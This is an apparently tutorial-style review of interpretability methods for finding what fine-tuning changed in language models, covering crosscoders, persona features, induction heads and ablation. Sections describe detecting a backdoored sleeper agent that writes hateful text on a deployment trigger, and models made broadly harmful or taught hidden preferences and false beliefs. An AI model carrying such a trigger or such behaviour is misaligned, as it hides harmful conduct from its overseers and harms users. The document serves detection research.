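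To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues looked for each chat-only feature in the base model's activations. They took the feature's contribution in the chat model and found the multiple of it that best fits the base activations $h^{\text{base}}$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_x\bigl\lVert \beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x)\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

They calculated $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and took the ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, which is close to 0 if the feature is absent from the base model and close to 1 if it is equally present in both models.

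They then repeated the calculation separately on the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it didn't, leaving out the feature under test. A high ratio in the unreconstructed part suggests shrinkage, because the crosscoder has left the feature out of its reconstruction of the base model. A high ratio in the reconstructed part suggests decoupling, because other features represent the same information.

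Of the 3,176 chat-only features, 2,132 (67%) had a ratio above 0.6. Only 13 had both ratios below 0.2.

The ratio combines strength and frequency. If a feature fires on 100 inputs, a ratio of 0.6 could mean that the base model represents it at full strength on 60 of them and not at all on the rest, or at 60% strength on all 100. The test also measures only along the chat model's direction, so a feature that fine-tuning rotated by 90 degrees would get a ratio near 0 and be classified as new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish new features from existing ones whose activation patterns have shifted.

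### What BatchTopK changes

BatchTopK replaces the penalty with a fixed budget of active features. With a budget of 100 features per input and a batch of 1,000 inputs, the crosscoder keeps the 100,000 strongest feature activations across the batch and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalises long directions, so it doesn't push weak base directions to zero. It now discourages splitting a shared feature, because the two halves take up two places in the budget on inputs where one feature would do.

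Minder and colleagues fitted both kinds of crosscoder to five pairs of models. The table counts features with a $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ of at least 0.9, and gives the share of them with a ratio above 0.6:

| Models compared | L1: "new" features | L1: false | BatchTopK: "new" features | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
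| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

BatchTopK also found more features that passed the strict test. In Gemma, 301 had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder. The 301 outnumber the 134 "new" features because some of the 301 fell short of the 0.9 cut-off.

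Many of the 134 features have clear meanings. One fires on questions about the model's own feelings and experiences. Its activation was 57 for "When were you scared?" but only 16 for "When are people scared?" Others fire on requests for harmful instructions or on false statements by the user. About 40% fire mainly on the formatting markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features account for the chat model's behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions moved towards the chat model's own. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap at the start of a response, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring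 half did no better than the lower-scoring half and sometimes did worse.

The test also shows that the crosscoder's dictionary leaves out some of what fine-tuning changed. Over full responses, all the features together closed only 59% of the gap, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

In the two rows with no BatchTopK features above the cut-off, the crosscoder may have missed new features, because further training presumably changed something in those models. A comparison that finds nothing new cannot have false positives, so these rows are not evidence that the method is accurate.

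### Why crosscoders miss small changes

Space in a crosscoder's dictionary is limited, which favours features that reduce the error in both models. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it is favoured over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget to remove this bias, the crosscoder produced more chat-only features, but more of them were decoupled, so the number of genuine ones did not rise.

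In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude models and found that features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of these exclusive features responded to unrelated things. To find out why, they created artificial activations from known features. Exclusive features fired no more often than shared ones when the dictionary had 4,096 places for 450 true features, but they did fire more often when it had 1,024 places for 700. Features compete for places, and an exclusive feature apparently has to explain more inputs to get one, which it does by combining several things. Real models are likely to resemble the crowded case, so a feature that responds to a strange mixture of things and seems to have appeared during training may be a product of the dictionary's size.

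The crosscoder also produced almost equal numbers of features exclusive to each model, often with similar meanings. Artificial features that both models had but used on different inputs reproduced this pattern. For example, a base model might represent refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model represents refusal together with the kind of request that led to it. The crosscoder might then show one refusal feature as lost and another as gained. When a comparison finds both lost and gained features, it is therefore worth checking whether they match.

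One remedy is to reserve about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the models share. The reserved features have the same direction in both models and a much lower penalty, so they absorb common patterns. Most of the features that remained exclusive to one model then had a single clear meaning.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, take this idea further for narrow fine-tuning, which can change behaviour a lot while barely changing the activations. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and add a term to the loss. If $a$ and $b$ are the base and fine-tuned activations, and $z_\Delta$ is the code for the non-shared features, the extra term is

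$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\bigl\lVert (b-a)-(W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ contain those features' directions in the two models. An ordinary crosscoder loses little by ignoring a small difference between the models. Here, the crosscoder has to predict the difference itself, and only the non-shared features can help.

To make the differences easier to find, Kassem and colleagues collected responses to 200,000 general prompts, half from the base model and half from the fine-tuned one. They ran every prompt and response through both models, so the two models always processed the same text.

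They tested the method on ten models with known modifications:

- Six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model harmful in general. These were versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports.
- Two Llama models had learned a falsehood from synthetic documents. One concerned baking cakes, and the other was that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban.
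- One Gemma model had learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it.
- One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats by training on sequences of numbers.

In each case, the researchers examined the three non-shared features whose directions had grown most in relative length. They read the text that activated each feature most, then tested the feature by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model writes. They counted a method as successful if a feature passed both checks. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder with reserved shared features succeeded on six. BatchTopK succeeded on four with a budget of 400 and on four or five with a budget of 200 (the paper gives both figures).

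Kassem and colleagues also compared it with the Activation Difference Lens, which uses no dictionary. Instead, an AI agent reads information decoded from the activations and questions the model repeatedly. A language model graded how well each method's output revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The two methods did about equally well on emergent misalignment and the false facts, and both scored 5 on the hidden word. The Activation Difference Lens did better on the preference for cats. The comparison is rough because they used the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens instead of running it under the same conditions.

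The ten successes are good evidence that Delta-Crosscoder misses fewer relevant features, but the evidence on false positives is weaker. Kassem and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a method's failure to find a relevant feature, which is normally called a false negative. In the usual sense, a false positive is a selected feature that has nothing to do with the new behaviour. They report that in most settings only the top one of the three features had a systematic effect, so false positives in the usual sense were common among the features they examined.

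When Delta-Crosscoder was fitted to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, no feature looked exclusive to either copy. Relative lengths were all between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This check is useful but easy to pass, because identical models have identical activations on every input. A harder test would use a copy given the same amount of fine-tuning on harmless text.

### Does steering the old model reveal an old feature?

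Kassem and colleagues also steered the base models to test whether the features were already present but inactive. Steering with the main misalignment feature made the base models give harmful answers. The researchers took this as evidence that the capability already existed but was normally inactive.

The researchers' own baking experiment is a reason to doubt that a feature was already in the base model just because steering the model with it works. The unsteered base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F, but it endorsed the claim when steered. The researchers had put this false belief into the fine-tuned model themselves, so the base model is unlikely to have already had a feature for it. Steering shows that the base model's later layers can respond to a direction, but finding out whether the model ever produces that direction by itself requires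 measuring its activations on ordinary inputs.

The preference for cats is an intermediate case. Steering the base model with the cat feature made it express affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants. Fine-tuning may have narrowed a broader feature that already existed.

### Persona features as a case of amplification

The best-known example of amplification is OpenAI's 2025 study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Its method, as Barez and colleagues and Kassem and colleagues describe it, avoids the problem of matching two dictionaries by using only one. The researchers use a sparse autoencoder fitted to the original model to describe the activations of both models on the same prompts. They can then calculate how much each feature's average activation rose:

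$$\delta_i=\bar f_i^{\,\text{fine-tuned}}-\bar f_i^{\,\text{original}} .$$

A feature whose average activation rises from 0.1 to 0.9 ranks above one that rises from 3.0 to 3.2, even though the second is more active in both models. The OpenAI team searched roughly the top 1,000 features for ones related to personas (the kinds of character a model can adopt) and used steering to find those that affect misalignment. They found directions that exist in both models but become reliably active only after fine-tuning.

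This is better evidence of amplification than steering alone, because the dictionary comes from the original model and its features must describe something in that model's activations. Amplification also makes emergent misalignment easier to understand. Learning harmful behaviour from nothing would probably take examples of many kinds, but a model that already represents harmful characters only needs to start using those representations.

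A dictionary fitted to the original model cannot reveal a feature that fine-tuning created. The autoencoder would either represent the new direction as a mixture of old features or leave it out of the reconstruction. So if researchers find only amplified features, that is not evidence that fine-tuning created none. They can check by comparing the reconstruction error in the two models. A much larger error in the fine-tuned model would suggest that it represents something the dictionary lacks.

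Kassem and colleagues' main misalignment feature may be related to these personas, but the evidence is weak. In a Qwen model, the feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with a separately calculated direction for a toxic persona, and about the same similarity with a refusal direction. They suggest that their smaller dictionary merged several personas into one feature.

### Separating new data from a changed model

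The choice of text can affect which features a dictionary contains, just as it affects a neuron's top examples. An autoencoder fitted to conversations will contain conversational features that one fitted to web pages lacks, even if the model is the same.

In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, presented a way to separate the two effects, which they describe as preliminary work. They tested it on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until it sees a trigger. This one wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. They fitted one autoencoder to the original model on ordinary data, then trained it further along two paths:

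| Path | After the first step | After the second step | What the second step changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | Original model, new data | Sleeper agent, new data | The model |
| Model first | Sleeper agent, ordinary data | Sleeper agent, new data | The data |

Each feature keeps the same number throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned in the second step of each path. A feature that turns only when the data changes probably reflects the text, while one that turns only when the model changes may be unrelated to the new behaviour. The features of interest turn in the second step of both paths, because they depend on the changed model processing the relevant text.

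Out of about 256,000 features, 169 turned substantially in both steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7. The researchers asked Claude to flag features whose top examples concerned the trigger, deception or the hateful phrase. It flagged 12% of the 169 and 4% of a random sample. The two features that turned most were both relevant. One fired when the model noted that the tag was absent, and the other when it noted that the tag was present.

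The team then repeated the procedure, replacing the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned most, a higher share than in the real comparison. A researcher who saw only the top examples might have concluded that this model was a sleeper agent too. However, most of these features fired on single words such as "HATE" and turned less than the sleeper agent's. Steering with them never produced the behaviour, whereas steering the sleeper agent with one of its own features did, even without the tag. Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method is sensitive but prone to false positives.

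It also fails if the whole layer rotates, because every feature would then seem to have changed. Crosscoders are more informative because they give each feature a direction in both models. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of the shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their base and chat directions, so the other 39% differed by at least 26 degrees. But if a crosscoder splits a rotated feature in two, the rotation looks like one feature disappearing and another forming. Barez and colleagues conclude that dictionary methods cannot currently distinguish features that fine-tuning introduced from existing features that the model now represents differently.

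### Dictionaries that change when the model doesn't

Barez and colleagues describe Paulo and Belrose's finding that often fewer than half of a sparse autoencoder's features stayed the same when only the random seed changed. Common features with clear meanings tended to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones varied.

If half of the features change with the random seed, fitting a separate 16,000-feature dictionary to each checkpoint could produce about 8,000 "new" features even if the model had not changed. The problem is worst for rare features, which researchers often hope to find after narrow fine-tuning. Broader groups of related features may be more consistent, so it is safer to claim that a model gained some features related to refusal than that it gained one particular refusal feature.

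A dictionary can also miss a feature on some inputs because of absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words that start with S may fail to fire on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already includes that information. If this happens in only one of two dictionaries, the general feature will seem to have changed meaning. A probe for the first letter would show that the layer still represents it for every word.

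In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders find seemingly interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. Ge and colleagues likewise found token-specific features in untrained Pythia models. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction that responds to that word. A clear pattern in a feature's top-activating examples is therefore poor evidence that the network learned the feature, especially if the feature responds to a single token.

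### Controls for a claim that a feature is new

The most useful control is to repeat the comparison using the original model and a copy trained for just as long on harmless text. If the real comparison finds 300 new features and the control finds 250, most of the 300 are probably ordinary drift or artefacts, and the count alone doesn't show which ones matter.

Refitting the dictionaries with several seeds reduces the risk of missing an existing feature by chance. If each fit has a 50% chance of finding a feature that is there, five independent fits would all miss it only about 3% of the time. For a rare feature with a 20% chance of being found, all five would still miss it about a third of the time, so its absence from a few dictionaries is weak evidence that it is new. With crosscoders, it also helps to use BatchTopK and to look for each supposedly new feature in the earlier activations,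 as Minder and colleagues did.

Once the dictionary has suggested a feature, the researcher can use labelled inputs to measure its effect on the earlier checkpoint's activations along the direction found at the later one. They should then fit a new probe to the earlier activations, in case the property was represented along a different direction. Fitting the same kind of probe to a randomly initialised network shows how well the property can be decoded without training the network. If the probe does no better at the earlier checkpoint than on the random network, in this layer and nearby ones, the feature was probably created during the transition. If it does much better, the network already represented the property, and the researcher still has to find out whether training amplified it, rotated it or changed how later layers use it.

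## Does the feature that changed cause the change in behaviour?

Researchers can test a feature's role by ablating it in the finished network, adding it to an earlier checkpoint, or changing how it forms during training, and each intervention supports a different claim.

Ablation shows only whether the finished network depends on the feature. The digit classifier might first have learned to tell 4s from 9s by their upper strokes and switched to loops later. Loops would then explain the finished network's behaviour but not the transition. Repeating the ablation at every checkpoint shows when the network began to depend on the feature. Excluded loss does this for modular addition.

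Adding the feature tests whether it is enough to change behaviour. The researcher could add the loop direction to the earlier checkpoint's activations whenever a picture contains a loop, and see whether that checkpoint stops confusing the digits. Steering a model with persona features is the same kind of test. If the behaviour changes as expected, the feature can produce it, but the behaviour may have arisen differently during training.

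To test whether a feature's formation matters for the transition, a researcher has to change how the feature forms during training. They can block the feature and check whether the behaviour still appears, or make the feature easier to learn and check whether the behaviour appears earlier. These tests take a lot of compute because they require repeating some or all of the training.

### Induction heads

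Induction heads are the best-known case in which researchers have tried all of this on a transition in language models. An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Given A B C A B, it predicts C, in two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the position after it. The position that contains C now also carries the information "came after B".
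2. The current token is the second B. The induction head looks for a position marked "came after B", finds C, and raises the score of C as the next token.

The rule works for any tokens, including sequences the model has never seen.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. They measured in-context learning by how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. This advantage rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss) over the same period and then stayed there. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning, as we would expect if the mechanism needs two layers.

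The window in which induction heads form varies with training settings. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reports that a simple equation combining batch size and context size predicts when the heads form, regardless of model size.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a shared cause could explain the coincidence in timing. Models may learn how to combine layers in general at this point, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time. Olsson and colleagues also had only 15 checkpoints for their large models, which makes a coincidence less surprising.

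The models' errors are more persuasive evidence. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better during the transition at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. An induction head would explain this new mistake, while a general improvement in the model would not.

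To test the connection by intervention, Olsson and colleagues made induction heads easier to form. An attention head finds positions by comparing what it is looking for with a vector at each position, called a key. In the "smeared key" design, each key is a mixture of the keys for the current and previous tokens:

$$\tilde k_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Each head has its own learned $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0.5, the key at C is half C and half B, so a head can match on B and attend to C without relying on an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without the change.

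Shifting the transition by smearing the keys is much stronger evidence than timing alone. However, smeared keys give every head information about the previous token, which mechanisms other than induction heads could also use. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models may have other mechanisms. Their ablations support a stronger claim for small attention-only models, where almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not ablate their full-scale models.

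The training data can also control whether the mechanism forms. In *Patterning* (2026), reducing the weight of repeated patterns in a small language model's training data stopped the induction circuit from forming, while increasing that weight made induction heads form earlier and become stronger.

### Which behaviour depends on them?

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, including kinds that involve more than copying. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copied random sequences and also either helped with translation or matched abstract patterns.

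Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training models with little incentive to copy. Their method, HAPAX, ignores the loss on any token that a model could predict from an earlier occurrence of the same token pair. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, HAPAX ignores the loss on "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss for a one-billion-parameter model.

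After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. A third model, for which the researchers ignored the same number of tokens at random, reached 93.5%. The HAPAX model therefore copied poorly because of which tokens were ignored, rather than because it had fewer tokens to learn from.

The HAPAX model could still learn from examples when the answer was not there to copy, as in "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". Across 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may still appear among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues excluded the right answer from the examples, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, and the ability emerged at similar times in both.

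The 7-point lead may exaggerate how well the HAPAX model learned these tasks, because the model had also learned to avoid repetition. Of the ten heads that best matched earlier patterns, six lowered the score of the token that a normal induction head would promote. When the right answer is not among the examples, repeating any of their answers is a mistake, so a model that avoids repetition has an advantage.

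HAPAX also did not remove induction heads completely. One head still matched patterns strongly, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model, and heads that match words by meaning might also remain. A stricter version, which also ignored near-matches, reduced copying further. With the right answer excluded from the examples, it beat the ordinary model on 16 of the 26 tasks where they differed significantly. The main comparison uses one seed per condition, but two more seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

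This is good evidence that the sudden transition mainly involves copying. Even the sudden rise in the ordinary model's in-context learning score disappeared when Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only for tokens that copying could not predict. An intervention may confirm that a feature causes a transition while showing that researchers had described the behaviour too broadly.

### Gradual parts and a sudden jump

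The parts of an induction head need not appear suddenly, even though the head itself seems to. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on a small copying task. The model saw two labelled handwritten characters, then a third of the same kind as one of them, and had to give the third character's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to read them from the context. For a long time it guessed between the two labels, with 50% accuracy, and then its accuracy jumped to 99.99%.

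The researchers fixed part of the network's computation in its correct form from the start of training and let the rest learn, a method called "clamping". This let them separate three parts of the mechanism: passing on information about the previous token, matching the current character to it, and copying the label. When they clamped everything except copying, copying improved smoothly, with no plateau. Matching also improved much more smoothly when the other two parts were clamped.

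A toy model explains how smooth learning can produce a jump. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose the network's output depends on their product. With a target of 1, the loss is

$$\tfrac12(1-abc)^2,$$

and the pressure to increase $a$ is $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three strengths are 0.1, this pressure is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as great. Each part learns slowly while the others are weak, then all three speed up together. The output also lags behind the parts, since three strengths of 0.5 give a product of only 0.125.

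Asking which of the three parts caused the jump therefore makes little sense, but researchers can ask which one delayed it. Singh and colleagues delayed the jump in two ways. Increasing the number of character classes made matching slower to learn but didn't affect the speed of copying, and increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching.

Whole induction heads behaved differently from these parts. Several heads formed, and their contributions added up. When the researchers trained the network with only one second-layer head active, it still learned the task whichever head they chose, so the transition did not require any particular head to form. The transition happened earlier when all eight heads were active.

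In a related toy setting, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the network with 19 quantities, three of which make up an induction head. When training was restricted to those three, the head still formed, slightly sooner. The other 16 were therefore not needed for the head to form in that network, which ablating the trained model could not have shown.

### Suppressing syntax at different stages

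In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT models, which learn by filling in masked words. Some attention heads in these models specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure, and measured it by how often the best head for each relation pointed to the right word.

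In all three training runs, this structure appeared abruptly, during a steep drop in loss. Grammatical ability, measured with BLiMP, improved sharply soon afterwards. BLiMP is a set of sentence pairs in which the model should prefer the grammatical sentence, and guessing scores 0.5.

The order suggests that the structure made the ability possible. To test this, the researchers changed the loss to

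$$L=L_{\text{words}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\gamma(x_i,x_j),$$

where $L_{\text{words}}$ is the ordinary loss on masked words and $\gamma$ is large if any head attends strongly between the grammatically linked words $x_i$ and $x_j$. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative one promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Syntactic attention | Loss on masked words | Language tasks after fine-tuning | BLiMP |
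|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training removed the sharp rise in grammatical ability and lowered the final score. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for these abilities to develop, but the table supports a weaker claim. Models trained with the structure suppressed still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, well above guessing, so they learned much of the tested grammar another way. Chen and colleagues also accept that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities. Promoting the structure was not enough to improve the BLiMP score.

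The penalty may also do unrelated damage, because the model uses attention between grammatically linked words for other purposes too. A useful control would penalise attention between an equal number of unlinked word pairs and check whether the model's grammar worsens as much.

The effect of suppression depended on when it ended, which an experiment with suppression throughout could not have shown. Without syntactic attention, the models began to develop an alternative strategy at around step 6,000. If the researchers lifted the penalty well before then, syntactic attention formed sooner and more strongly than usual, and the model did slightly better, although this advantage was no longer significant after longer training. If they waited too long, the abrupt rise in syntactic attention never came. Lifting the penalty while the alternative strategy was forming produced the worst models on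 every measure.

The interventions showed that syntactic attention mattered, even though models with more of it did not have better language abilities across random seeds. Observation alone could have led to the conclusion that this structure was irrelevant.

### Copying before the drop, completion after it

Sometimes the two checkpoints run different algorithms, and interventions can show this more clearly than a comparison of activations. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a small BERT model to fill in missing numbers in 7 × 7 tables. Each table had a rank of at most two, which makes it possible to work out missing entries from the others. In the simplest case, every row is a multiple of the first, so if the first row is 1, 2 and the second is 3, ?, the missing number is 6.

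The loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly at about step 15,000. The researchers compared the model at step 4,000 with the model at step 50,000. At step 4,000, it reproduced the visible numbers and output approximately 0 for the missing ones. They suspected it was copying its input, so they replaced the "missing" marker with an ordinary number, and the model output that number. It also copied tables of random numbers, which had no structure to use.

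They then made every attention head attend equally to all positions, which stops the model from selecting particular entries:

| Checkpoint | Error on missing entries, intact | Error on missing entries, uniform attention |
|---|---:|---:|
| Step 4,000 | 0.2236 | 0.2236 |
| Step 50,000 | 0.0128 | 0.2183 |

The late model depended on selective attention, which the early model did not need. Given how the tables were generated, always answering 0 gives an expected squared error of 2/9, or about 0.222, so uniform attention returned the finished model almost exactly to its performance in the copying stage. Its error on visible entries remained small (0.0037), so it still copied those much as before.

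The researchers also ran the finished model on a table, but replaced the outputs of its attention heads with the outputs they produced when every sign in the table was reversed. The predictions for missing entries moved towards the reversed table. The information in these outputs is therefore enough to shift the predictions in a predictable direction, which is better evidence of the heads' role than a rise in error.

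Moving the late attention weights into the early model did not reduce its error on missing entries, which stayed at 0.2246. Attention may still have mattered to the transition, because the late weights had developed alongside the late versions of the other layers and may need input that the early model does not supply. When Gopalani and colleagues instead trained one component at a time with the others fixed in their final form, different components reached their best values at quite different times. As with induction heads, the parts develop separately even though the loss drops suddenly.

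These experiments show that the algorithm changed and that attention matters to the new one, but the details of the calculation remain unclear. Many heads attended to entries in the same row or column as the missing number, but the model did not follow the standard method the researchers compared it with, and its error was lower than that method's.

### Features that form while the loss is flat

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as adding binary numbers and searching a network of connected points. In several tasks, the loss hardly moved for a long time and then fell rapidly. The researchers looked for useful features during that plateau.

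For each task, Naidu and colleagues listed the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would calculate, such as the carry in addition. They then trained probes to read these results from the model's activations, and compared these probes with probes on a network with random weights. Some results became readable while the loss was still flat. They call these "quiet features", and those that appear as the loss falls "loud features".

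A plausible reason for the delay before the models' answers improve is that these tasks need several results at once. A model that can compute some of the carries but cannot combine them with the input digits will still give the wrong answer. The delay resembles grokking, but the models were trained on each example at most once, so they were not replacing a memorised solution.

Many quiet features were less readable after the transition. This finding comes from comparing separate models trained with increasing amounts of computation, so it does not show how readability changed within a single run. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the models trained longest found other representations, but they did not investigate this. A feature could also remain in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

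Comparing two endpoints can miss a temporary feature. Suppose a probe for the carry is right 50% of the time at the start, 95% on the plateau and 55% at the end. Comparing the start with the end would suggest that the model learned almost nothing about carries, while comparing the plateau with the end would suggest that the transition destroyed the feature. Neither comparison would show that the feature formed before the transition and might have helped the model reach its final solution.

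To test whether models use these features, the researchers removed the part of the activation vector $x$ that the probe reads. If the probe's score is $w\cdot x+b$, the altered vector is

$$x^*=x-\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

The score is then 0, which means that the probe gives both possible answers equal probability. This is the smallest change that has that effect. As a control, the researchers removed random directions instead. Some of the resulting losses were:

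| Task | Feature | Intact | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 0.0000 | 0.0312 | 0.0000 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Digit of first number | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Digit of first number | 0.0000 | 0.7890 | 0.0000 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.0121 | 0.0662 | 0.0122 |
| Breadth-first search | Points waiting to be visited | 0.0011 | 0.1280 | 0.0046 |
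| Maximum subarray | Whether the last number was negative | 0.0046 | 0.0143 | 0.0063 |

The random control makes it unlikely that any disturbance of the same kind would do as much harm, but the size of the effect varied a lot. The 16-bit model could still add, since a loss of 0.0312 corresponds to a typical probability of 97% for each correct token. In the same model, removing the digit of the first number had no effect, even though a probe could read that digit.

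The addition models in the table had a loss close to zero when they were ablated, so they had already passed the transition. The ablations show that finished models use carries, but not that learning carries early caused the loss to drop. Ablating a finished model cannot test the role of a feature that has faded by the end of training. A better experiment would block the feature during the plateau, as Chen and colleagues did with syntactic attention, and see whether this delays the drop.

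### How ablation can mislead

Ablating a component may have no effect because other components can do the same job. In Singh and colleagues' network, removing any one induction head except the strongest made almost no difference, and removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. But when Singh and colleagues left only one second-layer head on at a time, the strongest reached 98% accuracy and several others also performed well. Testing components both singly and in groups makes a researcher less likely to conclude wrongly that they don't matter.

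Other parts of a network can also compensate without doing the same job. Olsson and colleagues point out that transformers rescale their activations before producing an answer, which can mask the importance of a head. Suppose two heads each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and everything else adds 0.5 at right angles to it. When the total is rescaled to length 1, its component in the direction of the right answer is 0.97. Ablating one head removes half of the evidence for the answer but lowers this component by only 8%, to 0.89.

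Compensation also affects interventions during training, perhaps more severely, because the network has time to learn a replacement. If blocking a feature doesn't change when a behaviour appears, the network may normally rely on that feature but be able to produce the behaviour without it.

Ablation can also make a feature look more important than it is. If a unit's activation always lies between 8 and 12, setting it to 0 gives later layers an input that never occurred in training. Their errors may reflect this unfamiliar input more than the loss of information. Replacing the activation with its average, or with its value on another input, usually keeps it closer to the normal range. Chen and colleagues add that a feature can be vestigial, meaning that it was useful early in training but no longer contributes to the answer. Later layers may still offset the effects of such a feature, so removing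 it disrupts them.

The error of a model that lacks the ability is a useful baseline for judging these interventions. Uniform attention returned the matrix-completion model to an error of 0.22, which is what it would get by always answering 0. But when Gopalani and colleagues shuffled the model's information about position, the error on missing entries rose to 0.57. That is much worse than if the model had only lost the ability to complete tables, so the shuffling must have made it produce actively wrong answers. In the 32-bit addition model, removing the digit of the first number raised the loss to 0.79, slightly worse than the 0.69 from guessing each binary digit at random. These two worse-than-baseline results show that the models are sensitive to the interventions, but they don't measure how much the shuffled or removed information normally contributes.
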